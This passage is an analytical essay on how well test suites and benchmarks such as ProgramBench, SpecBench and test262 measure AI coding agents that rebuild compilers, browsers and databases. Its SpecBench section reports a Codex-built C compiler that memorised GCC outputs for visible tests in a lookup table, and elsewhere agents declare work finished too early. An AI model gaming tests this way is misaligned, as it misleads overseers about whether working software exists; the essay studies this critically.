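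The visible tests probably matter most. If a MirrorCode agent's copy fails 60 visible tests, the failures show that the copy is unfinished and give the agent 60 examples of what to fix. In ProgramBench, the agent has to invent commands, run them on both the original program and its copy, and compare the results. It can check any input this way but has no list of inputs worth trying, so the copy will look finished once the agent can't come up with more.

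The agents' behaviour fits this explanation. In 98% of the ProgramBench runs, the agent submitted its program before reaching either limit. Yang, Lieret and colleagues conclude that the limits didn't hold the models back, which is probably right, but the agents stopped with much of the work undone. GPT-5.4 made an average of 16 calls and spent 33 cents per program, while Opus 4.7 spent $3.81, about a 66th of the cost of its gotree copy. A larger budget alone would have changed little, since the agents didn't use the one they had. They needed a reason to continue, and failing tests or a harness that prompted them to keep working could have provided one.

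### Can anyone find the hidden commands?

The two teams also disagree about what makes a task fair. According to the ProgramBench paper, the MirrorCode team chose its first four programs by hand, looking for ones that a human engineer could plausibly rebuild under similar conditions. Yang, Lieret and colleagues did not select programs this way for ProgramBench. They argue that nobody can decide consistently which details of a program matter. For example, the eighth decimal place is irrelevant in most calculations but can be crucial for a satellite's path. They therefore treat everything the original reliably does as part of the task. They consider every task solvable because the agent can run any command that a test runs.

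The blog post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* objects that an agent may have no reason to run the command that would reveal some of a program's behaviour. Its extreme example is a program with a backdoor, which behaves normally unless the user types one particular string. Anyone who knows the string can check what it does, but no sensible amount of experimenting would uncover the backdoor.

The post also describes a real case. The tests for seqtk, a tool for biological sequences, use two subcommands that the agents' documentation doesn't mention. Yang, Lieret and colleagues had reported that an audit of all 200 programs found no such tests, so the audit missed at least this case. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the two subcommands make a perfect score on seqtk practically impossible. But they can't explain why most copies failed more than a quarter of their tests, since most tests concern documented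 features.

The post suggests letting agents see at least some of the tests or their results, and giving important features more weight. A reader commenting on the post asks how well people would do. Nobody has a good answer for ProgramBench, whose creators ran no study with human programmers but guess that an average program would take a person or a team days, if not weeks or months. John Yang, one of the creators, compares the criticism on the podcast BenchTalks to early doubts about an older coding benchmark, which people had also called impossible. He says he couldn't write FFmpeg from scratch in a month but that a model might. His argument supports hard benchmarks in general, but it doesn't address the missing information in the seqtk task, where a more capable model would still have to guess that the commands exist.

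The company Vetto later audited ProgramBench and made 50 new tasks of the same kind. *ProgramBench Vetted* lists repeated tests among the problems Vetto tried to avoid. If 300 of a program's 770 tests checked slightly different versions of the help text, a copy that did little more than print help would pass 39% of the tests. Repetition doesn't affect whether a copy gets a perfect score, but it makes partial scores hard to interpret. Yang, Lieret and colleagues themselves warn that the percentage of tests passed is not a reliable measure of how much of a program works.

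### Later scores and a better harness

For about a week, no model had fully rebuilt a ProgramBench program. Lieret (2026), in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, then announced that GPT-5.5 had completely rebuilt one program at two effort settings, once in C and once in Python. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists GPT-5.5's scores on 13 May as 0.5% of programs fully rebuilt (one program) and 13.5% with nearly all tests passed (27 programs). Opus 4.7 fully rebuilt none and passed nearly all tests on six.

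GPT-5.5 leads here, whereas Opus 4.7 was ahead on MirrorCode. This may be because working out a program's behaviour without any tests is a somewhat different skill from making a long list of tests pass, but the benchmarks differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

The best evidence on the harness comes from *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which divides the work on each ProgramBench program between two roles. An analyst studies the original and writes down how it behaves, and an implementer writes the copy from those notes without running the original. The analyst then compares the two programs and lists the differences for the implementer to fix. This repeats for a set number of rounds. If a new version doesn't compile and further attempts also fail, the harness returns to the last version that compiled.

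The analyst's list takes the place of the failing tests, which ProgramBench does not provide, and the fixed number of rounds prevents the agent from stopping early. With this procedure, Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, passed 55.7% of the tests, up from 34.9% without it. This is more than Opus 4.7 passed in its original runs. Some of the gain may come from spending more time on each program.

Yang, Bao and colleagues also trained the model on similar tasks. Starting from 30,459 open-source projects, they automatically produced 1,648 programs with documentation and tests, so such targets are fairly easy to make in large numbers. Training alone raised the score from 34.9% to 42.8%. With the new procedure, the trained model scored 56.3%, only about half a point more than the untrained model using the same procedure.

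## What the builds have in common and where they differ

The table below compares eight of the builds. "Source visible" means the agents could read the code of an existing program that did the same job. Costs are what the tokens would have cost at public API prices, and dashes mark missing figures.

| Target | Oracle | Source visible | Duration | Lines | Cost | Human attention | Main defect found afterwards |
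|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | C test suites, real programs, GCC | no | 2 weeks | about 100,000 | just under $20,000 | redesigning tests and harness | wrong results with integer sizes and signs |
| JSSE (JavaScript engine) | test262 | no | 6 weeks | about 170,000 | $4,619 | about 4 hours | up to 703 times slower than Node |
| Gojiscript (JavaScript engine) | test262, other engines | yes | 2 months | about 58,000 | – | planning tasks, reviewing code | slow |
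| Fable 5's JavaScript engine | test262 | no | 8 hours, plus 1 to finish | 30,043 | – | one prompt | 2,089 test cases still failing |
| HTML parser in JavaScript | html5lib-tests | yes | 4.5 hours | 9,000 | $29.41 | eight prompts | took 3.4 times as long as html5ever |
| Ladybird's JavaScript front end | C++ front end, test262 | yes | 2 weeks | about 25,000 | – | hundreds of prompts | crash involving the garbage collector |
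| Bun | Bun's own tests, Rust compiler | yes | 11 days | 1,009,272 | about $165,000 | most of the builder's time | 19 regressions |
| Copy of gotree | gotree itself, most of its tests | no | 14 hours | – | $251 | none during the run | one failing test in 2,001 |

All the agents had an oracle to check their work against. The C compiler cost 20 cents per line, Bun 16 cents, JSSE just under 3 cents, and the HTML parser about a third of a cent. Access to existing code doesn't explain these differences, since Bun's agents could read the whole original. The two expensive builds ran 16 and 64 agents in parallel, while the two cheaper ones mostly ran one agent at a time. Parallel agents may use a lot of tokens on reviews and conflicts, but the C compiler and Bun were also harder projects.

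### What the suites left unmeasured

Most of the defects in the last column involve something no test measured, and some of these gaps are much easier to close than others.

Differences between debug and release builds are probably the easiest to catch. One of Bun's regressions appeared only in release builds, so tests run on a debug build could not catch it. Rare inputs take more work, but random program generators and fuzzers reach many of them easily, as they did with Regehr's compiler bugs.

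Speed needs a separate score. Agents can evidently improve it, since JSSE became several times faster at running test262 once Matos made speed the goal. Code structure is the hardest to test. People can review it instead, but most of these builders wanted to avoid reading the code.

In these cases the tests were correct for the behaviour they checked. Some projects also had faults in the script that ran the tests and counted the results. These faults can make the score too high, as when a program that did nothing passed 79% of test262, or too low, as when a script reported 190 failures that the compiler had not caused. JSSE's script silently skipped a whole folder.

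Scoring faults take much less work to find than gaps in coverage. Two checks are to run a program that does nothing, which should score about zero, and an established program, which should score about as well as it does elsewhere. Comparing the number of tests run with the number of test files would have revealed JSSE's missing folder. None of these checks can find a gap in coverage, because finding one takes new tests or somebody using the program.

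### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, attempted a larger project with weaker checks. In January 2026, it announced that its agents had written a web browser of over a million lines in about a week. The chief executive's post saying that the browser "kind of works" got over 6 million views (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

The browser is called FastRender, and *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) is an interview with the engineer who ran the project. The agents had copies of the standards for HTML, CSS (which controls how pages look), JavaScript and the DOM (the tree of elements that a page's scripts can change). Many comments in the code refer to these standards. The agents also got feedback from the Rust compiler and, at least in the early versions, from comparing screenshots with a "golden sample", a picture of the correct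 result.

Browsers have their own conformance suite, Web Platform Tests, but Lin doesn't mention it in the published parts of the interview or in his article. The agents may have run some of it, but nothing in his account suggests that it guided their work as test262 guided the work on JSSE. An agent can see from a screenshot that a page looks wrong, but not which rule the browser broke, and screenshots cover only the pages that somebody chose.

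Two days after the announcement, a programmer tried to compile the browser and got 34 errors. embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, also reports finding no version that compiled cleanly among the latest 100 commits. Automatic build checks had been failing, and recent changes had gone in anyway. embedding-shapes guesses that the agents never ran the compiler. That seems wrong, because Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that hundreds of agents compiled at the same time and that the disk could not keep up.

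Lin's agents compiled the code but were allowed to commit it with errors. He had first required every commit to be correct, but a single typo could then stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once, so he decided to accept a small, steady rate of errors. He says this approach needs a "green" branch, a separate version that an agent regularly repairs before release. Cursor seems to have published the code without one. Carlini instead made his checks stricter when new features kept breaking old ones.

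Cursor soon fixed the build, and Willison got the browser running on 19 January (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). The name on its tab was garbled. Google's home page had wrongly styled buttons and a huge plus icon floating near one of them, and Willison's blog showed a closing quotation mark several times instead of once. Both pages were legible, though, and he was impressed.

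One agent had put the unfinished JavaScript engine behind a setting, which left JavaScript switched off. Another had added QuickJS rather than wait for the project's own engine. The agents also used an existing library for part of the page layout, although Cursor had described the browser as built from scratch. Lin blames his instructions, which didn't specify what the agents had to write themselves. A conformance suite would not have helped here, because borrowed code passes tests as well as original code does.

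FastRender is the only one of these programs with a published measurement of its structure. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems the company assesses, and 2.1 for architecture. The company expects changes to take about four times as long as in a well-built program. It sells this kind of analysis, so it has an interest in finding problems. The article also cites an estimate that building the browser took 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would cost several million dollars at list prices, at least a hundred times the cost of Carlini's compiler.

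The lack of a conformance suite does not seem to explain all of this, judging by embedding-shapes' next project. Annoyed by the publicity, he built the single-agent browser that inspired Matos to start JSSE. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that the browser used no outside Rust libraries and displayed his blog. FastRender had about 80 times as many lines. A person who looks at the pages and directs one agent can evidently do part of a test suite's job, at least for a basic browser.

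Cloudflare's *Introducing Kitesurf* describes a later browser whose builders combined the two methods. Agents worked to pass the Web Platform Tests, while people chose which features to build and in what order, and focused on the architecture themselves.

### SpecBench: do the features work together?

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) measured how well a high pass rate indicates that a program works, using 30 programming tasks. The reference implementations ranged from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to 110,000 for an operating system kernel.

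For each task, the agent got a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. The held-out tests combined the same features and added no new requirements. In the database task, for example, the visible tests covered joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately. A held-out test might use a query like this one:

```sql
SELECT departments.city, COUNT(*)
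FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.dept = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.city
HAVING COUNT(*) > 5;
```

The query lists the cities where more than five employees work. The grouping code has to treat `city` as a column from the second table, and in some of the agents' databases it didn't. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues subtract the held-out pass rate from the visible pass rate, so this database had a gap of 65 percentage points.

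They ran Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, about 2,000 times in total. Nearly all the models scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, so those scores hardly distinguished good programs from bad ones, but the gaps did. Models that did better on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had smaller gaps, but even the best models had some. Claude Code, running the model that wrote Carlini's compiler, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points. Giving the agents more steps did not reliably shrink the gaps, and sometimes the worst ones grew.

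The gap also grew with the size of the project. It never exceeded 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 on tasks over 25,000 lines. The paper's headline figure is that the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in size (27 in the main text). This figure is for the 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rather than for a typical run. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

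The larger gaps on the large tasks may also come partly from thinner testing. The small tasks had an average of 53 visible tests and the large ones 54, although the large programs were about nine times as long. That is about ten tests per thousand lines for the small tasks and just over one for the large ones, so the study can't separate the effect of program size from that of test density.

### A compiler that looked up the answers

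The largest gap between visible and held-out test results came from a C compiler written by Codex. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Instead of compiling, its program recognised each test and produced the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

The same run had earlier produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search method, AIDE, keeps many versions of a program and builds on the one with the highest visible score, so it chose the table. Three of the four people who wrote the paper helped create AIDE, which makes the result more credible.

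Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which normally means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The term fits the table of answers, but they found such deliberate tricks to be rare. Much more often, the agent wrote features that worked separately but failed together, which is also a common honest mistake. Without results from human programmers on the same tasks, we can't tell how much of the gap is specific to AI.

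Adding tests of combined features to the visible set had mixed results. On the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task had only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement is about three tests. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues think that more tests help if an agent could have built the feature correctly but had no reason to, and can make results worse if the feature is too difficult for it.

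### What this means for large suites

A suite like test262 has far more tests per line of code than anything in SpecBench. JSSE had nearly 600 test scenarios per thousand lines of finished code, while SpecBench's JavaScript task had about two visible tests per thousand lines of its reference implementation. The tests in a large suite also overlap more than they seem to. Every test262 program that checks dates, for instance, also uses functions, objects and errors, so an engine whose features can't work together would fail thousands of tests.

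Zhao and colleagues ran Carlini's compiler on the tests for their C compiler task, and it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. The gap was 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for agents using AIDE on the same task. By their figures, more than 40 of its 50 held-out failures came from invalid programs it should have rejected, a weakness other testers had also found. It passed over 97% of the tests with valid programs that combined features.

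This comparison favours Carlini's compiler in two ways. Half of the held-out tests came from the torture tests, which his agents had used throughout. His agents also worked for two weeks, while the SpecBench runs typically took two to four hours. The paper says the compiler was built under continuous human supervision and only against the torture tests, but Carlini says his agents worked without active human intervention and could also check their work against other suites, real programs and GCC. Still, a large and varied set of checks seems to remove most of the gap for the kinds of program it includes.

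No conformance suite tests every pair of language features, let alone every larger combination, since a thousand features can form 499,500 pairs. GPT-5.5's JavaScript engine got ordinary programs wrong and JSSE could not finish some benchmarks, although both had passed tens of thousands of tests. A builder with thousands of small tests would probably learn more from ten large programs that the agent has never seen than from another thousand small tests.

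A score for speed needs the same precaution. In an earlier study in the paper's appendix, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. In 73.8% of cases, the program ran faster by itself but the AI training job that used it did not. Some of these may have been real improvements to a part too small to matter, but agents that see only the score for that part can't tell whether the whole job got faster.

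### How reliable the published accounts are

Most of what we know about these builds comes from their developers. Carlini and Sumner work for Anthropic, which sells the models they used, and Lin works for Cursor, which sells a tool for running such agents. Matos, Grunert, Willison and Kling weren't selling a model, but people who spend weeks on a project usually want it to succeed, which could also bias their accounts.

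The test results have held up best. An outside run of test262 came close to Matos's figure for JSSE. Carlini published his compiler's code, so outsiders could examine it, and he listed many of its faults himself. Cursor's announcement was weaker evidence because nobody outside the company could build the browser at first. Claims about people's time are harder to check. No one can confirm that Matos spent four hours on JSSE, or that Bun's port would have taken three engineers a year.

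Failed attempts are a bigger problem, because few people write about them. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finishing a project, and 20 people try. There is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds, and whoever succeeds is the most likely to publish. Readers would see an impressive result and not know that nine out of ten attempts fail.

Some failures do get published, usually as part of a success story. Carlini describes what earlier models couldn't do, and the expensive first attempt at the TypeScript port is known mainly because a later one worked. Grunert is a partial exception. In *writing a js engine using claude code*, he says he stopped before matching QuickJS because he had learned enough, though he thought he could match it in another couple of weeks.

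Benchmarks avoid most of this bias because they report every run. Although the scores on MirrorCode and ProgramBench are far apart, they are better evidence of an agent's chances of success than any single build. The weakness of benchmarks is that their designers choose the tasks and the tests.

### Counting the human work

Cursor's agents ran without help for a week, but only after months of work by people. Willison reports that Lin began the project in November and that people could stop a run but not steer it once it had started. Between runs, Lin changed the instructions. Early agents worked on obscure features because he had asked them to implement the standards, and they neglected speed until he demanded it and enforced time limits. The design of the first simple version also could not grow into a full browser.

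Lin's harness went through at least four designs. In the first, agents of equal rank coordinated through one shared file, with a lock so that only one agent could change it at a time. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 of them got about as much done as one to three. Carlini's locks worked with 16 agents, perhaps because each task had its own lock file. In Lin's next design, a planner gave work to a lead agent, which had to wait for its slowest worker. Lin then gave most of the jobs to the lead agent, which began to stop at random and declare the work finished too early. The final version has planners that can appoint further planners, and workers that each do one task and report back.

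The agents' running time and token counts don't include the work of building the harness. Not all of that work should be counted toward the browser, because Cursor can reuse the harness. The same is true of Carlini's test scripts, though he doesn't say how many hours he spent on them. Four hours may be a fair count of the supervision for a programmer who starts with someone else's harness, as Matos did with Claude Code.

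The test suites took far more human work than the harnesses. Shape of Code's estimate for C comes to ten minutes of an expert's time per test. Matos used the existing test262 suite, whose 50,000 files would have taken more than 8,000 hours to write at that rate, or about four years of full-time work. Many of them must have taken much longer.

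## How many real projects have such a target

Nobody seems to have counted how many software projects have a conformance suite or a reference implementation good enough for an agent to work against. A count would be difficult, partly because projects in different languages keep their tests in different places. *TestMiner* (Hora, Rojas and Robbes, 2026) points out that Python and Java projects typically have separate folders for tests, while Go and Rust projects commonly keep them next to the code. Even with a complete list of tests, somebody would have to judge whether each project's tests describe what its users need.

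The limited evidence suggests that very few projects have anything like test262. Many more could get a partial target, mainly by using an existing program as the test oracle.

### Four conditions

A fully specified target is a project whose required behaviour automatic tests or an existing program can check almost completely. Judging by the builds so far, such a project has to meet four conditions:

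- The required behaviour is stable. If the owners change their minds once they see the program, the tests have to change too.
- The tests don't depend on one implementation, so a new program can take them without copying the old one's internal functions.
- The tests cover nearly everything that users rely on.
- A computer can run the tests cheaply and judge the results itself, because an agent may need to run them thousands of times.

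Many existing tests are not independent in this sense. In a review of coding benchmarks, OpenAI notes that tests submitted with a code change can be too strict, because programmers write them to check that specific change rather than to define a standard any solution could meet.

The table applies the conditions to five kinds of project. The ratings are rough, since projects of the same kind differ a lot.

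| Project | Stable behaviour | Independent tests | Coverage of what users need | Cheap to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript engine | yes | yes | high, except for speed | yes |
| SQL database | mostly | yes, for queries | high for queries, low for crashes | yes |
| Old COBOL billing program | yes, during a port | the old program's output | whatever the saved records contain | usually |
| New mobile app | no | rarely | low | not very |
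| Research code | rarely | rarely | only cases with known answers | sometimes |

An SQL database comes close to a JavaScript engine. SQLite's developers wrote a suite called sqllogictest, whose tests look roughly like this:

```
statement ok
INSERT INTO t1 VALUES (3), (4)

query I rowsort
SELECT a FROM t1
----
3
4
```

The letter `I` means that the result is one column of integers. The word `rowsort` makes the test runner sort the rows before comparing them, because a database may return them in any order unless the query specifies one. SQLite's developers say the suite has 7.2 million queries, which they run on SQLite, PostgreSQL, MySQL, Microsoft SQL Server and Oracle to check that all five give the same answers.

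The five databases don't always agree, even when they work as intended. `SELECT 7/2` returns 3 in PostgreSQL and 3.5 in MySQL, so the builder of a new database has to choose which one to imitate. The queries also don't check whether data survives a power cut. SQLite's developers test this separately by replacing the part of SQLite that writes files with one that simulates a crash halfway through a change. The simulation reorders and damages the unfinished writes, and the test checks that the change took effect either completely or not at all. Another database would need its own version of these tests, because they work by replacing part of SQLite itself.

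COBOL conformance suites test compilers, so they don't check whether a port of a company's billing program is correct. The best oracle for that is the original program. An agent could run the old program and the port on last year's customer records and compare every bill. This would catch small differences in arithmetic. COBOL cuts off extra decimal places unless the programmer asks for rounding, so it stores a charge of $2.675 as $2.67. A port that rounds would charge $2.68, a difference of $10,000 over a million such bills.

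Last year's records don't cover every case, though. If it wasn't a leap year, they contain no bill for 29 February. The company also has to decide whether the port should repeat the old program's mistakes. And once prices or tax rules change, the old program is no longer a valid reference.

A new mobile app for booking haircuts meets almost none of the conditions. Its owners learn what they want partly by watching customers use it. A test can check that tapping a button makes a booking, but not that customers can find the button. Only parts of the app are easy to specify in advance, such as the rule for which appointments are free.

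The correct output of research code is often unknown, because finding it is the purpose of the research. Scientists can still test a simulation on simple cases that they can solve by hand, and they can compare a port's output with the old code's. But requiring an exact match may be too strict, because a port that adds numbers in a different order can give slightly different results and may be just as accurate. On most computers, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A scientist therefore has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

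### The suites that exist

The best suites are for programming languages, databases and the web. Dashes in the table mark missing figures, and the sizes are not comparable because they are counts of different things.

| Suite | What it tests | Owner | Size | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACATS | Ada compilers | Ada Conformity Assessment Authority | 1,821 tests | public |
| NIST COBOL suite | COBOL compilers | US government | 8,846 tests | public |
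| Java's compatibility kit | Java implementations | Oracle | – | licensed |
| ruby/spec | Ruby implementations | Ruby developers | – | public |
| WebAssembly tests | WebAssembly engines | a W3C group | – | public |
| test262 | JavaScript engines | TC39 | over 50,000 files | public |
| sqllogictest | SQL databases | SQLite's developers | 7.2 million queries | public |
| web-platform-tests | browsers | browser developers | roughly 2 million checks | public |
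| TH3 | SQLite | SQLite's developers | 50,362 test cases | licensed |

The suites get their expected results from different kinds of sources. For JavaScript, people derive them from a written standard. For Ruby, ruby/spec describes the behaviour of the main interpreter, which most people use, so that developers of other interpreters can match it. WebAssembly, a compact format for programs that run in browsers, has a written standard, a reference interpreter and tests, all kept together.

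Many small suites also exist for small formats and devices. Willison (2026) lists one from 2003 with 148 tests for finding a website's news feed, and another that Twitter published in 2010 for recognising items such as links in tweets. Agents can find such suites by themselves. In October 2026, Drew Breunig had Claude Opus 5.5 build an emulator for the Nintendo Entertainment System's processor inside a language model's weights, and the agent apparently found and used a set of processor tests from 15 years earlier.

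A suite may also cover only one side of a standard. Open Responses, a proposed common format for programs that talk to language models, has tests for the servers that run the models. In January, Willison wanted to write a client for these servers but found no equivalent tests for clients.

### Who paid for them

Governments paid for several of the early suites because they bought many kinds of computer. They could bargain for lower prices if they could move their programs from one supplier's machines to another's, which required different compilers to treat the same program alike. The US government funded a testing service and paid for COBOL, Fortran and SQL suites, according to Shape of Code.

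A COBOL compiler validation applied only to a narrow combination of products. In its report on a Control Data compiler, the Federal COBOL Compiler Testing Service limited its results to a named computer system and operating system release. The National Computing Centre in Manchester and a US federal office later produced a suite for the 1985 version of COBOL and issued it on magnetic tape. The suite is still useful, and Lowden (2023), in *gcc cobol status*, announced that a new COBOL compiler connected to GCC had completed all 8,846 tests.

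SofTech began writing tests around 1980 for Ada, a language that the US Department of Defense had commissioned. When Ada's use was at its height, five centres in the United States and Europe validated compilers. In one validation from the 1980s, 777 of the 1,865 tests that a compiler passed were programs with errors that it had to detect. Carlini's agents had few such tests for C, and their compiler accepted many invalid programs. The office that ran the Ada validation scheme closed in 1998, but compiler companies still wanted a common check, and ACATS replaced the earlier suite.

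C had so many competing compilers that private companies could make a living selling test suites. The British Standards Institution chose a suite from Plum Hall, and its US counterpart chose one from Perennial. The British body issued the first certificates on 1 September 1990, to three compilers at once to avoid deciding who was first. Certificates lasted a year, and the blog's author, who had made one of the three compilers, saw no benefit in paying £5,000 to renew. The British service closed after a few years, and the US one followed in 1998.

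The newer public suites mostly rely on competitors who need their products to behave the same way, as browser makers do. Most companies have no such reason to share tests. Two airlines gain little if their booking systems behave identically, and no competitor needs to match the output of a company's internal billing program.

### Closed and licensed suites

A suite can exist without being available to an agent. In 2011 Shape of Code reported that the GCC developers had no access to either commercial C suite and called GCC's own regression tests a poor substitute. Compiler vendors often bought both suites, for many thousands of dollars, because writing equivalent tests would have cost more.

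Java shows how an owner can use a suite to control who competes. A company needs to pass the official compatibility kit before it can call its product Java-compatible, and it needs a licence to use the kit. The Apache Software Foundation spent years asking for a licence to test Harmony, its open-source version of Java. Sun Microsystems, which then owned Java, offered terms that restricted where people could use Harmony. Apache refused and never got acceptable terms.

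SQLite's program and 51,445 of its test cases are free for anyone to use, but anyone who wants to run its most thorough suite must buy a licence. SQLite's *TH3* explains that this suite checks the compiled program only through its published functions, so another program with the same functions could in principle be tested with it. SQLite's developers designed the suite partly for makers of aircraft electronics, who have to meet strict testing standards.

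TH3 dates from 2008, so its owners were not reacting to agents. In February 2026 the developers of tldraw, a drawing library, joked that they would move their tests to a private repository. Willison (2026), in *tldraw issue*, reported this as a real plan, apparently prompted by Cloudflare's use of AI to rebuild much of the web framework Next.js in a week. Tldraw's developers explained that moving the tests would slow down their own work, and that the value of their product lies in good decisions about what to build.

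There seems to be no confirmed case of an owner withdrawing tests because agents had copied the program. Withdrawing them would give only limited protection, because people may already have copies of the tests and an agent can still run the original program to see what it does. An owner might still consider it worthwhile, since agents did much better on MirrorCode, where they could run most of the tests, than on ProgramBench, where they saw none.

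### How well ordinary projects are tested

Automated tests of some kind are far more common than conformance suites, though how common depends on the kind of software. *What Do Contribution Guidelines Say About Software Testing?* (Falcucci, Gomide and Hora, 2026) found that 78% of 200 open-source Python and JavaScript projects give contributors some documentation about testing. *Characterizing Open-Source Video Games from a Software Engineering Perspective* (2026) found automated tests in only 36 of 491 open-source games, or 7%.

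The 78% figure is a poor measure of how many projects have tests that an agent could use for a rewrite. The documentation covered unit tests, which check small internal pieces, in 71% of cases, but a rewrite usually makes many of these tests useless. It covered end-to-end tests, which use the whole program as a user would, in only 15.5% of cases, though the true figure could be higher because some projects may have such tests without documenting them.

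Most small fixes also come without new tests, even in popular projects. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) began with 5.2 million public GitHub repositories and kept the 11,854 Python projects that had at least 500 stars, a measure of popularity, and were not already in a well-known benchmark. Of the proposed changes that met its other criteria, such as touching no more than five files, 28% also changed a test. Existing tests may cover some of the rest.

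Other studies measure coverage, usually the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. *Exploring Sustainability in Scientific Software through Code Quality & Test Coverage Metrics* (2026) reports that scientific software projects had a median coverage of 21% and that many had almost none.

Older figures are higher, but they come from projects that publish their coverage, whose teams probably care more about testing than teams that don't. *Continuous Integration Theater* (2019) found average coverage of about 79%, but only a small fraction of its 1,255 Java and Ruby projects had published any figures. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) found figures for only 14 of 50 mature Java projects, which averaged 66%.

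Even high coverage can hide simple mistakes. This invented function gives members a 10% discount on orders over $100:

```python
def price(total, member):
    if member and total > 100:
        total = total * 0.9
    return total
```

A single test with a member who spends $200 runs every line, so line coverage is 100%. If the programmer had written `or` instead of `and`, the test would still pass, and every member would get the discount on small orders. SQLite's developers use a stricter measure, branch coverage, and apply it to each part of a condition separately. For this function it requires at least three tests: a customer who isn't a member, a member with a small order, and a member with a large one. The second would expose the mistake.

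SQLite's tests reach 100% coverage of the program's core. In 2023 SQLite had about 156,000 lines of code and 590 times as much test code. Yet the researcher Manuel Rigger found many cases in which SQLite gave a wrong answer, mostly in obscure conversions between data types. Coverage shows which code ran, but not whether the tests tried every important combination of values or checked for the right answer.

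None of these studies measures all four conditions, so they can't show what share of projects is fully specified, but it is probably very small. If 10,000 projects had a suitable suite, which seems generous, they would make up about 0.2% of the 5.2 million repositories. That comparison understates their importance, because many repositories are abandoned or trivial, while a few browsers, databases and compilers run almost everywhere.

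### Patches that pass the tests

METR (2026) studied projects that have good tests but no full conformance suite. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems in open-source Python projects and a fix counts as working if it passes existing tests. Four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 patches by AI agents from three of the projects, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

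After adjusting for the maintainers' strictness, METR found that about half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. The maintainers had also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models' test scores were about 24 percentage points higher than their scores from the maintainers.

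Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or didn't fully fix the problem, even though they passed the tests. More tests could catch many of the functional faults, but conventions are harder to turn into tests. The maintainers also rejected 32% of the human patches, which suggests that even people who know the project well don't share a very stable standard for good code.

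METR's *Research Update* (2025) had found a larger gap in a smaller study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks in two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the maintainers' tests. METR reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and found none that a project could merge unchanged. Only four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of these four. The original tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average, so the agent had still done much of the work.

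The agents in both studies had one attempt and no reviewer comments, which put them at a disadvantage to human programmers, who normally revise a patch after review. The newest models in the 2026 study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now more than a year old, and METR doesn't seem to have repeated the study with newer ones. Current agents would probably do better, especially with clear instructions about a project's conventions.

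The results still matter for a builder who plans to rely on tests alone. JSSE's users can judge the engine by what it does, and nobody has to approve each change. In an established project, other people have to read and maintain the code, so passing the tests is not enough.

### Making a target

A project without a suite may be able to get one. Willison argues that if people can reduce a problem to a robust set of tests, an agent is very likely to solve it eventually. Agents have made it easier to produce such tests, but every method leaves some decisions to people.

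The easiest way to get such a target is to use a program that already works, as MirrorCode does. The program's owner then has to decide which of its behaviours are mistakes and which customers depend on. For the billing program, an accountant may be better able to decide this than a programmer.

When differential testing finds that two programs disagree, somebody still has to decide which one is wrong. In 2013 the blogger behind Shape of Code generated 6,300 small C++ programs from a template, to test a then-new feature, and gave them to two compilers. The compilers disagreed about whether 39 of the programs were valid. Finding out which compiler was right would have meant studying the C++ standard, which the blogger didn't want to do. An agent could now read the standard, but some rules are ambiguous, and the standard's committee has to settle those.

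Tests written in a different language from the program they test, like Bun's TypeScript tests, can outlast that program. A team that expects to rewrite its program could convert its most important unit tests into tests that use the program only from outside. The team would have to decide which behaviour it promises to users and which details a new version may change. For instance, a test that requires an exact error message makes that message part of the specification.

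A specification-only library such as Breunig's whenwords starts from these decisions. Its author has to choose whether to describe an event 90 minutes in the past as "1 hour ago" or "2 hours ago", and every version of the library must then give that phrase to pass the tests. This works well for a small library whose behaviour fits in a table of examples. For a large program, writing the specification may take longer than writing the code used to.

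Models can also write the tests, but those tests may contain the models' own assumptions. Shape of Code reports that ChatGPT, when writing tests for C compilers, treated C's `short` type as having fewer than 32 bits. This is true on ordinary PCs, but the C standard requires only at least 16 bits, so a correct compiler for an unusual processor could fail such a test. If the same model writes both the tests and the program, it may make the same mistake in both, and the tests will pass.

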